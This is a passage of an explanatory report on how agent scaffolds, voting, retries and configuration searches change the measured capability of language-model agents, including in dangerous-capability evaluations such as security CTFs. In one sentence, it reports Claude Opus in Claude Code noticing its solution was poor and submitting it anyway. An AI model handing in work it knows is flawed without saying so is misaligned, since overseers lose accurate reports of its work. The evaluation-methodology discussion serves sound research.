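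To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes those turns contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Accuracy also declined somewhat when they contained no mistakes, presumably because the history was long. Larger models were just as prone to repeat the pattern of their own mistakes, but models that reason before answering were not. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

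The second assumption is too pessimistic for coding agents, which can run a test and try again. If an agent repairs three quarters of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 0.98 to 0.995, and its chance of completing 40 steps rises back to 82 percent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps on the hardest SWE-bench bugs and solved 22 of the 45. With a success rate of 0.98 per step and no repair, it would have solved about three.

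Extra steps can still do harm when the scaffold forces an agent to take them. Whenever an agent tried to finish before filling a set amount of context, Li and colleagues replaced that attempt with an instruction to keep working. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or declined. Qwen3-235B, for example, kept improving on search tasks up to 112,000 tokens but not beyond. Agents sometimes lost a correct answer they would have given earlier, although part of the fluctuation is ordinary variation, because each amount of context was tested in a fresh run. Neither regular summaries nor feedback from GPT-5 removed the plateau.

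### Information lost in summaries and hand-offs

Free disposal is an argument against replacing an agent's history with a summary. An agent that can see its full history could always summarise it and then act on the summary alone, so its best policy is at least as good as the best policy with only the summary. An ideal agent therefore gains nothing from losing the original, as long as the history fits in the context window.

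Real agents can do better with less input, as they did on SWE-bench with a small window, because a full window ends the run and long input can make a model less accurate.

Subagents lose information in a similar way. The main agent's instruction leaves out most of what it has seen, and the subagent's report leaves out most of what it found. Suppose a task depends on three details, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving a hand-off. All three survive one hand-off 73 percent of the time, but they survive two hand-offs only 53 percent of the time.

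This may be why general subagents lowered both models' scores on ProgramBench, but the experiment didn't measure what the messages left out. The subagents also used extra tokens and may have done poor work. The evidence for coordination is weaker than the evidence for the other mechanisms.

A hand-off can also do much more good than harm. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 42.8 percent of the tasks without a plan, 48.2 percent with a plan it wrote itself, and 57.8 percent with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They credit the quality of the plan, but the planner could explore the project for up to 500 turns before Qwen started work, so the gain includes a stronger model's search of the code. A hand-off is most useful when the sender knows something the receiver would have struggled to find out.

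### A scaffold the model doesn't know

Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning that they train it further, on records of successful agent runs. Most public collections of such runs come from a single scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models and the two models they were built from in other scaffolds. These are the pass rates on Verified:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
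|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, not fine-tuned | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Nebius, which was trained on OpenHands runs, scored 29 points lower with mini-SWE-agent, and Nex-N1 scored 35 points lower with it. The biggest drop was 44 points, for SWE-Lego with OpenCode. OpenCode couldn't parse the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action.

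Part of the drop in scores from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent must come from how poorly these small models cope with a bare shell. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the gaps, because a model's scores vary by fewer points without it. But Qwen3-32B lost 21 points in the same move without fine-tuning, which was 72 percent of its score and a larger share than any of the fine-tuned models lost.

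Comparing each model's gain from fine-tuning across scaffolds is more informative. Nebius gained 24.5 points over its starting model in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, however, gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Using a different scaffold from the one used in training can clearly reduce the gain a lot, but the size of the loss is hard to predict. The comparison is also less certain because the OpenHands scores of all four fine-tuned models come from their developers, whose settings may have differed.

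A model trained in one scaffold may do worse in an unfamiliar one, and this could happen just as easily with a simpler scaffold as with a more elaborate one. mini-SWE-agent, the smallest scaffold in the table, gave the lowest score for five of the six models.

### When more votes lower the score

Extra calls can lower accuracy even if the model, its input and the quality of each answer don't change. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens with majority voting.

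Suppose each question has two possible answers and the calls are independent. For an odd number of calls K, a question that the model answers correctly with probability p gets a correct majority with probability:

V(K, p) = Σ C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K

Here C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K answers are correct. More votes push this probability towards 1 if p is above one half and towards 0 if p is below one half, so in the second case the wrong answer becomes more likely to win.

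Now take a benchmark where the model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly with probability 0.85 and the other 40 percent with probability 0.45. Overall accuracy is 0.6 × V(K, 0.85) + 0.4 × V(K, 0.45):

| Calls | Easier questions | Harder questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 42.5% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 40.7% | 74.7% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 74.9% |
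| 9 | 99.4% | 37.9% | 74.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The first few votes help because accuracy rises quickly on the easier questions and falls slowly on the harder ones. After seven calls, accuracy on the easier questions can barely rise further, so the losses on the harder ones outweigh the gains. By roughly sixty calls, the vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of calls. With a share α of easier questions, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of a correct answer on easier and harder ones, it is about:

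2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For this example it comes to 7.1.

In practice, too, GPT-3.5's accuracy under voting rose and then fell as calls increased from 2 to 1,000 on a set of 500 fact-checking questions with four options each. In one case, the model gave the right answer 34 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 56 percent of the time, so a vote over enough calls would almost always pick that wrong answer.

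The effect occurs only when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, which is quite likely on multiple-choice questions. When a model writes code, its mistakes tend to differ, so they are less likely to outvote a correct solution, although the identical wrong patches in Agentless did outvote one.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

An agent that retries until its code passes a test avoids the problem with voting, but it depends on the quality of the test. However many attempts it makes, its accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit by letting models retry against HumanEval's ordinary tests and then checking the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests.

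Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set, so several of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget. Later attempts were also riskier, because a model solves the easy problems within a few tries, leaving mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Whether extra attempts make things worse depends on how one counts a wrong answer. Most benchmarks count it the same as no answer, so retrying can't lower the score as long as the test never rejects a correct program, though the score does stop rising. But when a hidden bug was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models in one experiment. If a hidden bug does enough harm, it is best not to make any attempts at all.

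The tests that agents write for themselves also reject correct programs, an error that Stroebl and colleagues left out of their experiments. An agent that retries after such a rejection can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so even an ordinary pass rate can fall.

### What better models should fix

Better models should get rid of problems caused by how a model responds to its input. Reasoning models already seem to have stopped repeating the pattern of their own mistakes, and Grok 4.1 Fast and the small GPT-OSS 20B answered about as accurately with an unneeded tool as without one. But general ability isn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost a third of its answers. GPT-5 did much worse with pooled tools, and of the three Nemotron models, only the largest did significantly better without its special tools. Developers may have to train models specifically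 to leave unneeded tools alone.

A better model can't fix a scaffold that cuts off its response, parses its tool calls incorrectly or deletes a requirement it needs. The model may be able to reopen a file, but it can't recover a deleted message that exists nowhere else. The scaffold also sets the rules for voting and testing. With a stronger model, the most common answer will be wrong on fewer questions, but on those questions more votes will still do harm.

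An agent can do worse when its scaffold differs from those its model was trained in. A developer can reduce this mismatch by training the model in more scaffolds or by building a scaffold around the tools the model already knows. Varied training doesn't fully solve the problem. Nex-N1 was trained on runs in several formats and did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but it solved only 15.6 percent of the tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent.

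## What does a capability evaluation miss if it tests only the richest scaffold?

An evaluation that uses only the most elaborate scaffold can underestimate a model, because agents sometimes do worse with more tools and more steps. Evaluators can't detect this from the score alone. The mistake is more serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a weapon or automate AI research, because its purpose is to find out what the model could do for a skilled user. A developer who picks the wrong scaffold for a product loses some performance and can switch later.

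### A score is only a lower bound

Let C be the set of configurations that a skilled and well-funded user could build, and S(M, c) the pass rate that model M can expect in configuration c. The evaluator wants to know:

K(M) = max S(M, c) over all c in C

In practice there is only time to test a small group T from that set, and the best result in T can't exceed the best in C:

max S(M, c) over T ≤ K(M)

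A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed in that configuration. A wrong guess about the strongest scaffold therefore always lowers the estimate, so slightly wrong guesses for ten models produce ten underestimates that don't average out. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, says after several tests that the results are probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation (efforts to bring out a model's best performance) could raise them substantially.

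The inequality applies to expected pass rates. A measured score can exceed K(M) if the run was lucky or the model had memorised the answers.

C also needs a limit, because any model would score 100 percent in a scaffold that contained the answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that a bare scaffold can badly understate a model's capability. But some of these scaffolds relied on rules written for one benchmark, which may have supplied part of the ability the test was supposed to measure. A sensible C contains only what a capable user could build without having seen the test tasks.

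Evaluators base judgements about risk on these bounds. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because of its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. An interval like this doesn't account for the possibility that an untested scaffold would do better.

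### The best scaffold can change with the model

An evaluator could safely reuse one scaffold if whatever worked best for the last model also worked best for the next. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give reasons to doubt this. They reanalysed nearly 30,000 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. For each benchmark, they estimated how far two scaffolds would agree about which models are better:

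ρ = (m + t/n) / (m + t/n + x + e/n)

Here m is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and x is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction. The terms t and e cover differences on individual tasks and matter less as the number of tasks n grows. If ρ is 1, the two scaffolds rank the models the same way.

The estimates ranged from 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard to 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI models in the other. If we ignore the terms that fade, 0.151 means the interaction varies more than five times as much as the lasting differences between models. That estimate is rough. It comes from 13 models in two scaffolds, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

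Adding more tasks would hardly help. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, and would add at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. But the ranking of fixed model–scaffold pairs was very reliable on all nine, at 0.935 or higher. An evaluator can therefore measure a model precisely in one scaffold and still know little about how it would do in another.

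Part of the interaction in HAL probably comes from faults, such as tool calls that a scaffold couldn't parse. These faults still matter to an evaluator, because a fault that affects only the new model makes it look weaker than it is.

The best scaffold can also differ between models from the same company. On the easier GAIA questions, when Starace counted every attempt, the best scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When he excluded attempts with technical errors, Haiku's best scaffold was now the worst for Opus. Some of the score gaps were only a few points on 53 questions, so they may be noise. Still, these results give no reason to assume that the best scaffold for one Claude model will be the best for another.

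### Five scaffolds around GPT-4o

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a single scaffold misses by comparing five of the best open-source coding agents that used GPT-4o on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Between them, the five solved 184 tasks. The best one solved 147 and missed 37 of the 184, while the other four each missed between 65 and 82. Only 52 tasks were solved by all five.

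Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could solve the 37 tasks the best scaffold missed, and that a better scaffold could recover them. The first conclusion is sound if the patches fixed the bugs. The second doesn't follow, because the comparison includes no reruns, and GPT-4o might have solved some of the 37 if the best scaffold had been run again.

Other experiments show how quickly the total number of solved tasks grows over repeated runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified and used the results to calculate how many tasks any five runs would solve between them. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite.

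| Five attempts | Average single attempt | At least one success | Five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scaffolds, GPT-4o (Lite) | about 39% | 61.3% | 17.3% |
| Reruns of DeepSWE-preview (Verified) | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Reruns of Devstral-2 (Verified) | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Reruns of SWE-agent, GPT-4 (Lite) | 17.9% | 31.3% | not reported |

The first two rows look much alike, although one changes the scaffold each time and the other changes nothing.

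We can use the last three rows to guess how many tasks five runs of the best GPT-4o scaffold would have solved. In those experiments, four further runs solved 16 to 35 percent of the tasks that an average single run failed. The best scaffold failed 153 tasks, so the same rates would bring its total to between 172 and 200. The five scaffolds together solved 184, near the middle of that range, so rerunning the best scaffold could have solved as many tasks as combining all five. The guess is crude because the models and tasks differ, and a scaffold that already samples many patches inside each run, as Agentless does, might gain less from being run again.

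It is still unclear whether different scaffolds can reliably solve different tasks. Liu and Han found no evidence of this among three mature coding scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues, however, estimate an 84 percent probability that, in HAL, a task's effect varies more between scaffolds than between models. HAL's scaffolds differ much more in their tools than those three do, and a task that requires a certain tool will favour any scaffold that has it. An evaluator probably gains more from adding a very different scaffold than from adding a third coding product.

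Whatever the cause, one run of the best scaffold missed at least 37 tasks that the model could solve. But the cause determines the remedy, since rerunning a working scaffold takes much less effort than setting up a new one. Reruns still help a lot with recent models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.6 percent of the tasks in a coding benchmark with one run and 81.3 percent with two.

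These totals assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that ten agents solved an average of 26.6 percent of Lite individually and 54.3 percent together. When a language model chose among the patches from a group of open-source agents, the group scored 34.3 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for its best member. The total can still be the right figure in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because in some harmful tasks, such as breaking into a system, the attacker will know when an attempt has worked.

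### One model, 39 or 61 percent

OpenAI's tests of o3-mini show how much an evaluation can miss if it uses only a simple scaffold. On 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 39 percent with Agentless, the fixed pipeline. It solved 61 percent, about 105 more tasks, with an internal scaffold whose tools let it edit files and debug repeatedly.

The two tests differed in more than the scaffold. The internal scaffold ran a slightly earlier version of the model, and the scoring rules were different. With Agentless, OpenAI averaged over valid patches only, as it had for o1, which should, if anything, have helped Agentless. A small difference between versions of the same model is unlikely to account for 22 points, so most of the gap probably comes from the scaffold.

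o3-mini looked clearly weaker than the older o1, which scored 48 percent, when both used Agentless, but o3-mini came first when it used the internal tools. OpenAI reported no result for o1 with those tools, so we still don't know which model was better with its best scaffold.

An evaluator who relied on experience with o1 would have chosen the wrong scaffold for o3-mini. In outside tests, o1 had done much worse in the OpenHands agent loop than with Agentless, so an evaluator could reasonably have inferred that OpenAI's reasoning models do better in a pipeline. Choosing a pipeline for o3-mini would have lowered its score by about 22 points. However, OpenHands and OpenAI's tools are different scaffolds, so the reversal may have as much to do with the quality of the loop as with the model.

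OpenAI rated o3-mini "Medium" risk for model autonomy, citing in particular its score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't discuss in the system card whether a score of 39 percent would have led to the same rating.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI did not test how the choice of scaffold affected results. For tasks about acquiring resources, such as setting up a server or a Bitcoin wallet, it used a simple scaffold it had written for o1. No model completed the full tasks consistently. Given the 22-point difference between scaffolds on SWE-bench, it is hard to know how much of o3-mini's failure was due to the model rather than the scaffold.

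The number of attempts also affected the comparison. With ten attempts at each competition in a benchmark of Kaggle machine learning competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37 percent, more than ten percentage points ahead of o3-mini. The difference was less noticeable with fewer attempts.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR has faced the opposite suspicion, that its scaffolds are too simple and that models would perform better in a commercial coding product. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models.

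METR normally uses one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is the plain agent loop. In Triframe, an advisor gives strategic advice before every action, several subagents propose actions, several others rate them, and only the highest-rated action goes ahead. Codex is also a plain loop, but it has a better file-editing tool and a much longer prompt. Claude Code can also start subagents at any point. An evaluator who wanted to test only the richest of these scaffolds would first have to decide what counts as rich, because Codex has more elaborate instructions than Triframe, while Triframe has far more elaborate control flow.

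METR compared Claude Opus 4.5's performance in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5's in Triframe and Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often Claude Code and Codex came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which weakly suggests that Triframe was better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

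METR also checked whether the test had been fair to the products. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Claude Code's score was still rising as it approached its 8-million-token budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result.

Some of the products' failures came from features that help human customers. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, though no user was present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

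METR also swapped its two default scaffolds, and in preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If this holds up, using either scaffold for both models would have underestimated one of them.

METR concludes that the products probably don't make a huge difference for other recent models either, and earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement. But the difference could still be large enough to matter. METR ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit that scaffold much better, and doubts only that switching models would more than double the time horizon. Doubling the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have raised it from 2 hours 42 minutes to nearly five and a half hours.

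The tie is also weaker evidence about newer models. A reply defending METR's work, in the discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, says that Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon is beyond what the test suite can measure accurately.

### A plain agent on a security benchmark

In the best-known case, a simple scaffold showed that earlier evaluations on InterCode-CTF had underestimated what models could do. The benchmark is a set of 100 challenges from a security competition for high-school students, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 and had suggested that the model's hacking abilities were low. The best previously published result, 72 of 100, came from EnIGMA, a scaffold with custom interactive tools. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues then solved 81 of 85 with a ReAct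 loop, one planning step and up to five attempts per challenge (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

These percentages (29, 72 and 95) exaggerate the effect of the scaffold. DeepMind used a different model. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research used GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview as planner and left out 15 challenges, most of which needed web pages no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85 percent, which is nine fewer than the plain agent solved. Some of the flags may also have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those challenges were probably just easy.

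Their own experiments give a cleaner comparison. Their first loop, based on the benchmark's original design, allowed ten actions, kept only the last five in view and cut each output to 500 characters. In that loop, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges with one attempt and 43 with ten. In the improved loop without the planning step, it solved 78 with five attempts. GPT-4o could therefore solve at least 35 more challenges than it had solved with ten attempts in the first loop.

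Most of the improvements were basic. The new loop kept the full history, showed longer outputs, allowed more turns, had common programs already installed and asked the model to reason before each action. Starting from 81, Turtayev and colleagues then undid one choice at a time:

- 73 solved with the original way of reading the model's commands, instead of a fixed output format.
- 77 with 10 turns instead of 30.
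- 78 without the planning step.
- 78 without the extra programs.

Differences of three or four could be chance, but the output format probably mattered. A more elaborate method, which explored several branches at once and kept the most promising, did no better than the loop with a plan.

The agent beat a more sophisticated one, but the original loop, which was even simpler, produced by far the larger underestimate. The case is therefore weaker evidence for simplicity than it is often taken to be.

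Turtayev and colleagues declared the benchmark saturated and recommended harder ones. It is now mainly useful for testing weak models. For example, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still uses it to test small models that run on local hardware.

Harder task sets leave more room for scaffolds to differ. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), four scaffolds together solved 17 of 33 security challenges, and three of them each solved one that the other three didn't. A fifth scaffold solved only ten, but one of those was a challenge that none of the first four had solved. Rerunning the same scaffold might produce a difference of one challenge, so this is weak evidence that the scaffolds have different strengths. But it does show that a scaffold with a low score can still raise the lower bound on capability.

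### The simplest scaffold is no safer a guess

A capability evaluation needs more than a bare loop, even though simple scaffolds sometimes match or beat elaborate ones on SWE-bench. With the simpler scaffold, o3-mini failed more than a third of the tasks it could solve with better tools. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent trailed Codex by nearly 16 points on Terminal-Bench.

The ablations by Fan and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two guesses, because they ran four models both in a full scaffold and with only a shell. Suppose one evaluator always uses the full scaffold and another always uses the shell. Their losses are measured against the better of the two:

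| Benchmark | Average loss, always full | Largest loss | Average loss, always shell | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.9 points | 3.6 | 10.0 points | 23.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 3.1 points | 6.7 | 3.7 points | 10.1 |

Testing only the full scaffold was much safer than testing only the shell on Verified, but the two choices were about equally risky on Terminal-Bench. Either evaluator would have underestimated at least one model on each benchmark. Both would have underestimated Mistral-Medium-3.5 on one benchmark, since it did better with the full scaffold on Verified and with the shell on Terminal-Bench. Several of these differences could be due to chance, and four models are too few to set a general policy.

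A single minimal scaffold is still a good choice for some purposes because it is cheap, outsiders can inspect it, and it puts every model under the same conditions. But those conditions don't bring every model equally close to its best performance. On Verified, a leaderboard that used only the shell would have shown the largest Nemotron model at its best measured score and the smallest at less than half of its best.

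## How can an evaluator search across configurations?

Neither the simplest nor the most elaborate scaffold is reliably the best for a given model, so an evaluator who wants the highest pass rate has to search across configurations. Testing them all is impossible, because six optional components already make 64 scaffolds, and each can run with different prompts, reasoning settings and token budgets.

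A test doesn't show a configuration's true pass rate S(M, c), only a noisy estimate of it:

ŝ(c) = S(M, c) + error

The budget also covers only a limited number of attempts. Trying more configurations makes it more likely that one of them is very good, but leaves fewer attempts to measure each one.

### A search in stages

An evaluator can test each configuration briefly at first, then use most of the budget on the few that perform best. With a benchmark of 500 tasks, for example, the evaluator could pick 50 at random for the search and hold out the other 450 until the end.

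1. Choose candidates that differ a lot. The list should include a minimal loop, a fixed pipeline, the model developer's own scaffold and an elaborate one with planning or subagents. With a few prompts and settings for each, this might make twelve configurations.
2. Check that each one works. The evaluator runs a few tasks, reads the logs and repairs any faults. A poor adapter can make a good scaffold look weak, as it did in *Claw-SWE-Bench*.
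3. Run all twelve once on the 50 search tasks and drop the weak ones, keeping perhaps four. Rerun those four twice.
4. Vary the components of the survivors jointly. If three components are in question, such as file tools, planning and summaries, the evaluator tries all eight combinations, twice each.
5. Run the best two configurations twice on the 450 unseen tasks.

For the first step, an evaluator can use the list from Barbaste and colleagues, who divide a coding scaffold into seven parts and give the smallest and largest version of each that they found. Coordination between agents, for example, ranges from Aider, which has no subagents, to Claude Code, whose subagents can start others.

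The third step should remove weak candidates without trying to name a winner. Suppose one configuration is truly five points better than the other eleven, which are equally good, and results vary between reruns as much as Liu and Han found. After one run on 50 tasks, the best configuration comes first only about 43 percent of the time but is in the top four about 81 percent.

Varying components together matters because they interact, as SWE-agent's search and editing commands did. It also makes better use of the data. Each component is on in four of the eight combinations and off in the other four, so its average effect is estimated from 400 attempts with it and 400 without. Adding each component separately to a bare scaffold would give only 100 attempts on each side of the comparison.

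Six components that can each be on or off give 64 combinations, which are too many to test, but a balanced selection of 16 can still include all four on-off settings of every pair equally often. The evaluator can't separate all the interactions this way, but that matters less than in a scientific ablation, because the aim is to find a strong configuration and the last step tests it directly.

Some automated systems also screen changes with little compute first. *SoL-Pi* (2026) starts with a broad set of changes to a scaffold and refines the promising ones. *StarHarness* (2026) tries each change on a single task and skips the larger evaluation if the result on that task doesn't change. One task is a strict test, since a change that lets the agent solve it half the time will be rejected half the time.

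### Why the winner looks too good

The highest score in a search is usually too high, because the winner tends to be a configuration that was lucky as well as good. Suppose twelve configurations all have a true pass rate of 50 percent, and each runs on its own random sample of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 points

The highest of twelve independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 61.5 percent, which is 11.5 points above its true score of 50 percent. If the evaluator then runs the winner on 450 fresh tasks, its expected score is 50 percent, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

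In practice, all twelve configurations would run on the same 50 tasks. An easy sample then inflates every score without changing their order. Only the variation that the configurations don't share can produce a false winner. If 13 percent of outcomes change on a rerun, this variation has a standard deviation of √(0.065 / 50), or 3.6 points, and the winner's expected advantage from luck falls to 5.9 points.

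| Equally good configurations | Separate samples of 50 tasks | Same 50 tasks | Same 450 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 points | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 12 | 11.5 points | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 15.9 points | 8.1 points | 2.7 points |

Testing every configuration on the same tasks therefore roughly halves the problem at no extra cost. But the sample can be unusually easy or hard for every configuration, which adds an error of about six points in either direction when the winner's score is used to estimate its score on the whole benchmark.

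Real configurations differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose their true pass rates have a standard deviation of three points. The top scorer of twelve configurations would lead the average by about 7.6 points on the same 50 tasks, but by only 3.1 points on new tasks. The search would still be useful, but an evaluator who reported the 7.6-point lead would overstate its benefit by more than a factor of two.

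If the evaluator runs two finalists on the final test and reports the higher score, that score also has a little selection bias. With two runs each on the same 450 tasks, the bias adds about half a point. *StarHarness* uses one group of tasks for the search, a second for choosing a version, and a third for the final score.

### Letting an agent do the search

An evaluator can also have a language model do the search. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AHE that starts with a scaffold whose only tool is a shell and repeatedly rewrites it. GPT-5.4 attempts the tasks, analyses the failures and edits the scaffold.

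Each round begins with at least two attempts at every task. A debugging agent reads the logs and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed. An editing agent then changes the scaffold, and can add prompts, tools, skills, subagents, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). For each edit, it records which tasks it expects to fix and which it might break. The next round tests those predictions, and the system undoes edits that didn't work. The editing agent can't raise the score by altering the grader, switching models or increasing the reasoning budget.

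Ten rounds took about 32 hours. On the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, the score rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for Codex. The finished scaffold was no longer simple, with 1,364 lines of code in its shell tool alone and 12 lessons from earlier failures in its memory.

Lin and colleagues also added the evolved components to the bare scaffold one at a time. Memory added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and the middleware 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the scaffold with only the new memory solved 63.3 percent and the complete one 53.3 percent, a gap of three tasks that could be chance. Lin and colleagues think several components prompted the agent to recheck its work, which used up turns on long tasks.

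The editing agent was poor at predicting the effects of its own edits. It anticipated about half of the tasks that the next version newly solved, but only 11 percent of the tasks that version newly failed. A human developer might do better, but the result is a good reason to measure a change's effect instead of trusting an argument for the change.

The gain would probably be smaller than 7.3 points on new tasks. AHE searched on the same 89 tasks used for its final score, and it kept the best version from ten rounds. If all ten versions had been equally good, the top scorer would still have looked about three points better than it was, given two attempts per task and the usual variation between reruns. The edits may also suit those 89 tasks better than new ones.

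Lin and colleagues checked the finished scaffold for overfitting by running it on another benchmark and with other models. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 75.6 percent of tasks, compared with 75.2 percent for the bare shell, a difference of two tasks, and it used 12 percent fewer tokens. Other models gained more from it on Terminal-Bench, including 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lin and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. But those models ran on the same 89 tasks as GPT-5.4, so their gains show that the scaffold isn't fitted only to that model, though they don't rule out that it is fitted to the tasks.

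### How much survives on unseen tasks

Two later studies ran AHE with separate tasks for the search and the final score. One of them, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. The average score of three models on the 34 test tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the search.

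With 34 tasks and two runs, the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of four points, so the result doesn't show that AHE is useless. AHE also had only five rounds with one attempt per task, and it ran without a component that collects ideas from public sources.

The other study had a much larger final test. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450, using GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning. AHE gained 9.0 points on the search tasks but only 3.1 on the unseen ones.

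Their own system did better, gaining 12.0 points on the search tasks and 8.8 on the unseen ones. It rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, test or function, and any code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. When they moved the finished scaffold unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain on unseen tasks was 3.4 points, so a scaffold found for one model can help another much less.

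One of their ablations shows how a search can choose the wrong version. With only the rule against task-specific edits, the scaffold scored 62.0 percent on the search tasks and 58.4 percent on unseen tasks. When problems the agent reported with its scaffold also guided the edits, the search score rose to 66.0 but the unseen score fell to 55.8. An evaluator with only the 50 search tasks would have preferred the second version. The 2.6-point drop on unseen tasks could be chance, but there is no sign that the four-point gain on the search tasks was a real improvement. Merging the useful edits from two separate searches then kept the search score at 66.0 and raised the unseen score to 60.4.

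Other developers have adopted similar safeguards. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) allows up to 40 rounds of search, chooses versions only by their scores on the search tasks, and freezes the scaffold before the final test. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by building their search set from 300 recorded runs from outside their test benchmarks, and they report gains on several benchmarks.

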